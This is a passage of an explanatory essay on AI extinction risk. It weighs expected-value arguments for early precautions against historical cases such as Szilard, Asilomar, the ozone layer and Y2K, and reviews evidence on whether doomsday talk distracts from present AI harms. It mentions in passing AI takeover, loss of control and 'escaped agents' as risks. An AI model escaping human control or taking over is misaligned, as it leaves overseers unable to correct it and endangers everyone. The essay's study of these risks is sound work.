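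| Date for machines that beat people at every task, 2022 to 2023 | Yes | Yes | Earlier, from 2060 to 2047 |
| AI researchers in 2023 and summit guests in 2026 | No | No | 5% and 25% |
| Superforecasters in 2022 and the expert panel in 2026 | No | No | 0.38%, then 2% or 10% depending on progress |

Up to October 2023, AI researchers as a group came to expect advanced AI sooner and to care more about safety, but they did not come to think doom was more likely. The figures that seem to show a steep rise in fear since then compare different groups (AI researchers and people who work on existential risk) or different outcomes (extinction and the deaths of a tenth of humanity).

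Expert opinion may still have shifted a great deal in 2026. Hubinger, Amodei and Christiano all cited new evidence that thousands of other researchers have seen, and Mills's sources described widespread alarm inside two frontier companies. But no published survey has asked a broad group of AI researchers the same question before and after the summer of 2026.

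## How could worrying early prevent harm?

Worrying early about AI can be justified even if p(doom) is low, as long as the risk isn't negligible and people can do something useful about it. "Worry" here means taking a danger seriously enough to study it, pay for precautions and press governments to act, which people can do without feeling anxious.

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible, so people could not correct it afterwards.
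2. Prevention takes longer than the final warning would allow.
3. Early effort can lower the risk.
4. The effort costs little compared with the expected loss.

If all four are true, people should start before they know whether the danger is real.

### Can people wait and see?

Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction the way engineers could learn from jet crashes. If people permanently lost control of AI, they might fully understand their mistake and still be unable to fix it.

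The dispute is therefore about whether AI could do such harm and whether smaller failures would come first. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that they would. If they are right, much less of the work has to be done in advance. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from training a large model would have to monitor data centres all over the world, and it might remain even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for precautions that people can undo, such as incident reporting, than for an authority of that kind.

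The usual argument for starting early comes from Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take.

Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years away and that making it safe will take between 5 and 25 years, with every length in that range equally likely. If researchers start now, they have a 25% chance of finishing too late. If they wait ten years, that chance rises to 75%.

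It is easier to start preparing for an asteroid, though, because astronomers can calculate its path and engineers know roughly what they have to deflect. In 2005 nobody knew what kind of system an advanced AI would be, and some early safety theory has little bearing on language models. Amodei's comparison of older models to bacteria illustrates the same problem. But some preparation, such as training safety researchers and negotiating treaties, takes years regardless of the AI's design. By late 2026 it was also hard to call this work premature, since Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

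The premise that effort lowers the risk is the hardest to test, because nobody can measure the risk of extinction before and after a safety programme. Effort can also backfire, because a warning that a technology will be immensely powerful may attract people who want that power.

### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and that some programme of research and regulation removes a hundredth of that risk. With eight billion people alive, the programme saves

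0.05 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000,000

lives in expectation. "In expectation" means on average over many imagined worlds. In the real one, there is a 99.95% chance that the programme makes no difference to whether people survive, and a 0.05% chance that it saves everyone.

The best malaria charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life. At that price, saving four million lives would justify spending $20 billion. The table shows how sensitive this amount is to the inputs. The 0.38% figure is the superforecasters' median estimate from 2022.

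| Extinction risk | Effect of the programme | Lives saved in expectation | Worth paying at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Removes 1/100 of the risk | 4 million | $20 billion |
| 0.38% | Removes 1/100 | 304,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 5% | Removes 1/1,000,000 | 400 | $2 million |
| 0.0001% | Removes 1/100 | 80 | $400,000 |
| 0.0001% | Removes 1/1,000,000 | 0.008 | $40 |
| 5% | None | 0 | Nothing |
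| 5% | Adds 1/100 | −4 million | Nothing |

A sceptic who accepts the superforecasters' figure can still support a billion-dollar programme if it works. The programme's effect matters as much as the size of the risk, though people argue mostly about the risk, and the effect can be negative. If a programme has a 51% chance of removing a hundredth of a 5% risk and a 49% chance of adding the same amount, it saves only 80,000 lives in expectation.

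Besides costing money, prevention could delay benefits. If slowing AI by a year delayed medical advances that would save four million people a year, about one in fifteen of the world's deaths, the delay would cancel the whole benefit in the first row. Russell answers that uncontrolled risks destroy benefits too. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear power capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Rising costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back, but an industry does have a selfish reason to avoid a disaster like Chernobyl.

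### The trouble with tiny probabilities

Philosophers get far larger numbers by counting people who haven't been born yet. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

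Another of Bostrom's calculations assumes a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives and cuts the risk by one part in 10²⁰. Those inputs multiply to 10³⁰ lives, but the value he states comes to 10²⁰. A reader who couldn't reproduce the result quoted the calculation in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Either number outweighs every ordinary good cause, so a ten-billion-fold discrepancy doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, which is a reason to distrust the method.

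If you always act on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, anyone can exploit you by making a big enough promise. A stranger could ask for your wallet and promise to save a trillion lives by magic. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can, giving him the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise to save more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

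It can be sensible to act on a small probability, as people do when they wear a seat belt, which has well under a one-in-a-million chance of saving your life on a given trip. But we know roughly how much seat belts help from crash records, and nobody has such records for AI safety research. The objection is therefore weak against the first two rows of the table, if the programme's effect is real, but strong against anyone who makes up a tiny effect and multiplies it by trillions of future people.

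The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these calculations also contain mistakes. His paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* begins with cumulative risk. Humanity would reach Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives only if it survived for ten million centuries. For the chance of that to be even one in a hundred million, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, and making this century slightly safer doesn't achieve that.

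Thorstad's other argument is that a high risk makes prevention less valuable, which sounds backwards. Harris's *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* explains that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. On the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, one version of the model gives the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk as

f × v / r

where v is the value of one century and r is the risk in each century. If r is 20%, removing all of this century's risk is worth only five centuries. People who survive this century face the same 20% in the next, so they probably won't last long enough to produce an astronomical number of descendants.

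The model assumes that the risk continues. If superintelligence is dangerous mainly when it first arrives, surviving that period could lower the risk permanently, and the limit would no longer apply. The figure of four million lives in the first example stays the same either way, because it covers only people alive today.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 60% if nobody acts, and each percentage point in a public forecast frightens people into removing one point of risk. The real risk falls to 50% if the forecast is 10%, and to 10% if the forecast is 50%. Only a forecast of 30% matches the risk that remains after people react to it.

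In this example, a forecaster makes people safer by exaggerating, until they find out and stop listening. A conditional estimate such as "60% if nobody acts" removes the temptation to exaggerate, because it is true whatever people do next.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that it is inappropriate to call attention to AI's risks, because the safety culture of advanced societies will eliminate the serious ones. Russell replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Pinker's prediction therefore depends on people raising the alarm, which makes it a poor reason to discourage them from doing so.

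When prevention works, the original warning can look mistaken, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the related claim that people become complacent because no catastrophe has happened before. But someone whose warning was wrong can also use the paradox to claim credit for preventing a disaster that was never going to happen.

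Four checks help to separate averted disasters from false alarms:

- Somebody has measured the cause of the harm.
- People took precautions large enough to matter.
- Places that did less suffered more.
- The danger came back, at least partly, when people relaxed.

| Warning | Cause | Precautions | Where or when people did less | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1933 | Confirmed in 1939 | Secrecy, which failed | No useful comparison | Right, but the harm happened |
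| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Tests found little danger | A pause, then strict rules | No known outbreak after rules eased | Mostly a false alarm |
| Ozone layer, 1974 | Confirmed in the 1980s | Near-total phase-out | New emissions slowed the recovery | Averted disaster |
| Year-2000 bug, 1993 | Confirmed in many programs | Very large repairs | Little extra harm | Real fault, exaggerated danger |

### Rutherford and Szilard

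On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could set off another atom, and so on. This is Stuart Russell's favourite example of why nobody should feel reassured when an eminent expert calls something impossible.

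Szilard worried early. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after experiments had shown that uranium could release enough neutrons, he asked other physicists not to publish. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and its results helped alert German scientists. That summer Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Germany never came close to having one, but the American programme that followed the letter produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

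Szilard's worry was justified, but it helped to create the weapon. People who fear that a careless rival will build dangerous AI first have the same motive to build it themselves, so of the four cases, this one counts most against the view that early worry is always safe.

The Rutherford story is weaker evidence about how likely AI doom is. Rutherford was wrong about whether a technology was possible, while today's experts mostly disagree about whether a powerful AI would turn on people. The story is also famous because he was wrong. Hardly anyone draws a lesson from cold fusion, where most of the physicists who dismissed it in 1989 were right.

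### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people, though no such accident had happened. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that required tighter containment for riskier experiments. One form of containment was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

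Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. The authorities began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and laboratories have since done a huge number of these experiments without causing any known epidemic. The warning therefore fails the last check, although nobody can be sure that the earliest and crudest experiments were harmless.

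If the pause in some genetic engineering experiments was a mistake, it did little harm. It lasted about seven months, and scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Some participants still thought the pause was a waste, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for it.

AI researchers today also face a danger they have mostly inferred from argument and early experiments. But the biologists paused work in a small field with little money at stake, and they could test the hazard on mice. AI companies compete for trillions of dollars, and a test on a weak model may not show how a stronger one would behave.

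### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published calculations showing that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Two years later, research aircraft found high levels of a chlorine compound just where ozone was low.

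Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and later tightened it until production of CFCs had nearly ended. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA scientists have calculated that without controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. In 2018 scientists noticed that one of the gases, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

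This case supports the first two premises well. Some CFCs stay in the air for around a century, so waiting for skin cancer rates to rise would have meant decades of further damage. Even now, scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to last until the 2060s.

AI resembles the ozone case in that one country's precautions can't protect it from what other countries do. But a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, while nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI. Scientists could also measure ozone every day, but no instrument measures the risk of losing control of AI. Most importantly, governments agreed to the ozone treaty after they had seen the hole, and waiting for that kind of evidence works only if the first unmistakable damage leaves people alive and able to respond.

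### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. In 1993 the engineer Peter de Jager described the consequences in an article called "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies eventually spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and almost nothing serious happened on 1 January 2000.

The Year 2000 bug was a real fault that programmers found in a great many systems, and some systems they missed did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

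But Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain and had few problems too. If expensive repairs had saved the United States and Britain from collapse, those three countries should have suffered badly. Many countries that prepared less also relied less on computers, and all of them could use software that international suppliers had already fixed and repair minor faults as they appeared. These advantages probably explain part of why they had so few problems, but Italy had a modern economy whose banks and power stations used many computers. Repairs to critical systems were probably worth making, but much of the other spending probably was not.

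Consultants profited from fear of the Y2K bug, much as AI companies are suspected of profiting from fear of doom. But AI is in most ways a harder problem. Programmers knew when the bug would cause failures and how to fix it, and they could restart a system that crashed, whereas nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how to make it safe.

Researchers can make comparisons like the one with Italy for some AI harms, by checking whether companies or countries with weaker precautions suffer more cyberattacks or escaped agents. But if AI never causes human extinction, they won't be able to test whether precautions prevented it, because there will be no comparison group that faced the same risk with fewer precautions.

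### Does fear make people act?

A warning prevents harm only if it leads people to act. The largest body of evidence on whether warnings do this comes from experiments on "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person who saw the scarier message would be more in line with the recommendation than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

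The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. Fear still worked without that assurance, though about half as well, so the common claim that it works only when people feel able to act is too strong. Messages with a lot of fear did no better than messages with a moderate amount, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired.

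*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found, across 158 comparisons, that fear was more effective when people were also told that the recommended action works ("this vaccine prevents tetanus"). Telling them they were capable of taking the action made no clear difference. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject, when a message combined strong fear with little reason to think the remedy would work.

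Most of these studies concern health, where a person can get a vaccine or stop smoking, but nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence that way. Environmental problems are a closer match, and the evidence there is weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 in a partly different set of studies. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making people feel bad about the climate raised their willingness to share information by 12.1%, but none of the approaches got them to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees.

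Researchers also measure intentions much more often than behaviour. Only one of the 54 articles in the 2024 review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured whether people got vaccinated, and fear made no difference in that study.

A few studies have tested messages about AI itself. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly gave 1,200 Americans a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised the share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they were more convinced that regulation would work, but the differences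 between the three articles were too small to be statistically reliable. Johanna warns that she tested too many things at once and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising every demographic group. Jobs and children were the best themes. The paper suggests that reminders of death make people defensive, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of that theory and none held up. Another of the paper's explanations, that people struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives, seems more plausible. The messages were tested before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, which may have made that connection easier.

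### Fatalism

Fatalists believe AI is dangerous and that nothing they do will reduce the danger. They therefore put the expected value of trying at zero, whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 95%, and do as little about AI as someone who thinks it is harmless. If enough people who could have helped reason this way, their prediction becomes self-fulfilling.

Competition makes fatalism tempting. A company that wants everyone to slow down may keep going because it assumes its rivals will, and its rivals then cite that as proof that slowing down is hopeless. Each company may be right about the others, but together they create a race they all regret. Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work anyway, applies the same reasoning to one career. Amodei called the course of AI "inevitable" in January 2026 but argued in September that companies could control its pace, so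 people can abandon fatalism quickly.

One speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that AI is not like nuclear weapons and that fatalism is unwarranted. Even nuclear weapons are a poor reason for fatalism. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, because governments that distrusted each other agreed to limits they could verify.

Research on fear suggests that people who warn about AI should say what would reduce the danger and why they expect it to work. Fatalists may still be right that a particular plan or law would fail, however optimistic its supporters are. Hubinger's September post gave a frightening probability and said that nobody yet had a plan for superintelligence, which is close to the combination that made people most defensive in Witte and Allen's review. Coxon's thread, which he was replying to, at least raised the possibility of a temporary ban.

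## Does attention to extinction distract from the harm AI does now?

The case for early worry assumes that worrying does little harm compared with the loss it might prevent. Many people who study the damage AI already does think that worrying about extinction takes attention away from that damage. Politicians, journalists and donors have limited time, and while they discuss extinction, these critics say, they neglect people like the man who spends a night in jail because face-recognition software matched him to someone else's crime.

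In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) quotes the editors as calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and comparing them to "a magician's sleight of hand".

### What the critics say

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. The pause letter cited that paper in support of its demands in March 2023, and Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but said its hype "steers the discourse" towards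 imagined digital minds. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They wrote that company research on existential risk serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason, which looks wrong now that such models prove famous conjectures. But the harms they listed don't depend on that comparison, because better reasoning in one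 AI system doesn't help someone whom another has wrongly matched to a crime.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was angry with Hinton in particular. She told Fast Company (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*) that she had not seen him support the Google employees who protested about AI while he worked there. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker took this to mean that present harms were not existential for a man with millions of dollars. She thought his warnings distracted people from how a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

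Other critics worry mainly about the effect on regulation. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, says in the institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky* that the companies are really scared of "regulation today", and that talk of futuristic risks distracts from it. By October 2026 Gebru was describing the result as regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules that should restrain it. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reports that she accused AI executives of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. Two days earlier, several of those executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

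Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. She said Musk answered no, because climate change would not kill every human and AI could.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) consider the root of the problem to be ranking problems by expected value, which Musk's answer illustrates. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, and they accept that AI has long-term risks and that work on present and future harms could help each other. They think this can't happen when one side ranks problems this way, because extinction then always comes first, since no number of biased decisions can outweigh the loss of all future generations.

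They blame this on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. But the same thing happens if we count only people alive today. A 5% chance of killing all eight billion of them is 400 million deaths in expectation, which is far larger than almost any present harm from AI. So their worry applies more broadly than they suggest. It is also easier to answer, because money spent on a huge problem that nobody knows how to solve may achieve nothing.

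Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude limit for a technology that might end the species, he suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times that. His argument is a good answer to editors who dismiss the subject but a weaker one to Whittaker and Kak, because a danger can deserve serious attention and still get more than its share.

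According to the distraction argument, doomsday talk draws away public concern, political attention, and money and talent. Researchers can check these three claims separately, but only the one about public concern has had a proper experimental test.

### The Zurich experiments

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

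In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

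Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

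| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
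| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the last four rows shows the drop expected if doomsday headlines made people care less about present harms. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051).

The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall seen in May. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June estimate, which excludes a fall as large as May's. The June ratings should also be less noisy, because each person rated every statement, while in May each person rated only one statement of each kind. The simple average of the two results is −0.16 on a ten-point scale. Doomsday headlines may therefore make present harms seem slightly less important, but the experiments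 rule out a large effect.

All the groups in the June experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because an existential harm could end humanity. Perhaps many participants weren't imagining human extinction, or perhaps people give similar ratings on a ten-point scale to anything they consider very bad.

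The experiments have more serious limits. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing months of alarming news. The experiments also took place two years before Jacob Coxon's thread reached 169 million views. Most importantly, a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and senators have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction makes present harms *seem* smaller. The critics mostly claim that it pushes those harms down the agenda, which could happen even if everyone still thought they were serious.

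In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". When the study was published, Arvind Narayanan, who remains sceptical about extinction, admitted he had been wrong to think that attention to extinction distracts people from present harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He said he no longer believed the political version of that argument either, because since 2023 people who campaign about present harms and people who campaign about catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

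### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

Some people who fear extinction go further than Narayanan and argue that worrying about one AI risk tends to make people worry more about others. They say that learning about one danger of a technology seldom makes its other dangers seem smaller, just as someone who learns that a car's brakes are faulty doesn't become more relaxed about its airbags.

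The February result supports them. People who had read about existential risk rated AI as *more* capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In June the effect was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction. So the evidence for reinforcement is better than the evidence for distraction, but it is only one clear result, with the same limits as the rest of the study.

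Concern about present harms and concern about extinction may also stop reinforcing each other when party politics is involved. In Washington, some advocates of AI safety complain that the word "safety" has become hard to use because Republicans associate it with campaigns against bias and misinformation. They are making the distraction argument in reverse, that work on present harms gets in the way of work on extinction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the complaint some support. In it, the administration told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk, but backed tests for biological and cyber threats and research on controlling AI.

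### Political attention

The critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that an experiment on readers can't show how lobbying affects a government's agenda. A few dozen people decide which bills get a hearing, and they hear from lobbyists, advisers and chief executives far more than a typical reader does. Whittaker told Context in 2023 that there was a risk of the technology industry having too much influence over attempts to regulate it, and that meaningful rules would come from the people most at risk. Nobody can randomly assign governments to hear about extinction, so evidence of its effect on their agendas has to come from watching what politicians do.

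Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, made the first systematic attempt to answer this question in late 2023. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the social-media followings of people who campaign about present harms, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism.

His best political evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the Statement on AI Risk. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of hypothetical harms could draw attention and resources away from existing ones, called it "quite comprehensive". But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained, reasonably,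 that an international summit should deal with dangers that cross borders and leave bias to other bodies, but this is also how a topic gets dropped from an agenda.

ChatGPT raised interest in almost every AI topic in 2023, so campaigns about present harms could have grown and still received less attention than they would have without the doomsday talk. Grunewald tried to correct for this with a statistical model of Google searches that controlled for general interest in AI. For most topics he found no clear effect. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. Grunewald calls the evidence weak, since other causes could easily have affected several of these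 topics at once.

Later events don't clearly support either side. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and, within weeks, a law on companion chatbots. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

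Britain moved closer to what the critics feared in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and left out bias. But fraud and child abuse are present harms too. Governments in both countries also had their own political reasons to lose interest in bias, and a government that regards bias research as left-wing politics may stop funding it whether or not it worries about superintelligence.

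Loi and colleagues offer one of the few specific accounts of how influence might work. In 2022 a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. The placement does show that a funder worried about extinction had someone in a useful office. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which explains his selection at least as well as the fellowship does. Also, only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

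There is even less evidence about the media. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines finding that alarming coverage of AI often matches the themes of existential risk. To show that attention to extinction distracts the media from present harms, researchers would have to count stories about those harms over several years and estimate how many there would have been without that attention.

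### The argument, premise by premise

The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote it out in full. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
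- Companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians write bills about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI does today. Together, the two premises imply the conclusion. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

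They accept that investment soared but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they point out that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but it probably comes from their companies' wealth, since tobacco and energy executives were also influential and usually played down the risks of their products. Many people who were not executives also signed the Statement on AI Risk.

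On framing, Swoboda and colleagues cite companies that dealt with present problems. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. The researchers add that scaring the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it. On legislation, they cite Newsom's choices in 2024 and Biden's order.

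They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention isn't always zero-sum. But they concede that there could be some distraction. A developer who worries about bias might work on removing prejudiced text from the training data, which a developer who worries about superintelligence might consider useless.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", which is fair, but this doesn't mean it is false. They expect the critics to prove that talk of extinction caused each effect, and nobody has the data to prove or disprove that. Some of their examples are also weak. For instance, one apology for a faulty product is weak evidence of how companies talk to governments. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

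The effects involving executives look more plausible now than when the paper appeared in January 2025. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers, and the voluntary standards followed at the White House the next week. Future risks were prominent that month, executives took part in the discussions, and the result was self-regulation, as Gebru describes. But this doesn't show that governments would have written binding rules on bias or wage theft if nobody had talked about extinction. The Trump administration had opposed most binding rules on AI long before Coxon resigned.

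Data on political agendas can't settle whether extinction gets too much attention, because that also depends on how much attention it deserves. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, as Hubinger believes, politicians would be right to neglect other problems to deal with it, but even one hearing would be a waste if the chance is practically zero. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about distraction too, and Grunewald ended his comparison by suggesting that both sides should argue about the size of the risks.

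### Money and talent

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to research on AI safety. Marcus guesses that the whole movement has raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms, but they gave no timescale, so the sums are hard to compare.

The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two of the critics' organisations in 2023, the year when fear of extinction grew sharply. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. These are only two recipients of one foundation's money, and the increases might have been larger without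 competition from concern about extinction.

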